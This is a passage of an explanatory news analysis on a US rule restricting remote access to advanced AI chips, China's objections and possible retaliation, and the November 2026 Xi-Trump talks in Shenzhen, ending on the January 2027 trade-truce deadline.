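China objected the day after BIS released the rule. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it typical economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its laws to other countries' companies, according to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion': Chinese foreign ministry* (蔺, 2026). The second term accurately describes the rule, which governs when a Malaysian company may rent out servers in Malaysia.

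China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed and that China would take countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry did not specify the countermeasures or set a deadline, and it also asked for talks.

Beijing could retaliate simply by letting its suspension of an export ban expire. The ban covered exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and other critical minerals to the United States, and the suspension was due to end later in November, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

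Instead, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport in Shenzhen on November 18, which Chinese leaders rarely do for visitors, and they held talks the next day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose agencies had helped draft the rule, sat beside Trump. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi also called for more coordination on the security risks of AI and on keeping it under human control.

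None of this settled the dispute over chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the remaining disagreements. The visit didn't stop further restrictions either. The rule took effect on schedule, and five days after the talks the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies.

Xi's restraint still makes sense. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing blames the latest restrictions on divisions within the administration and sees Trump as its "best option" for preventing more. Xi could have lost that option by retaliating against Trump personally days after Trump's arrival. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), Garcia Herrero argues that the rule's limit is low enough to cover almost any AI data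 center, so China has a lot to gain from getting it changed.

Trump may be willing to bargain. He often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before meeting Chinese leaders, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. If the November rule was meant as leverage, he had not traded it for anything by early December. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group considers a middle path more likely than either bargaining over the controls or enforcing them strictly.

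The United States and China have until January 10, 2027, to extend their trade truce. That is more than five weeks before data centers must have licenses for their existing Chinese customers, so a deal could still keep some of those customers from being cut off.
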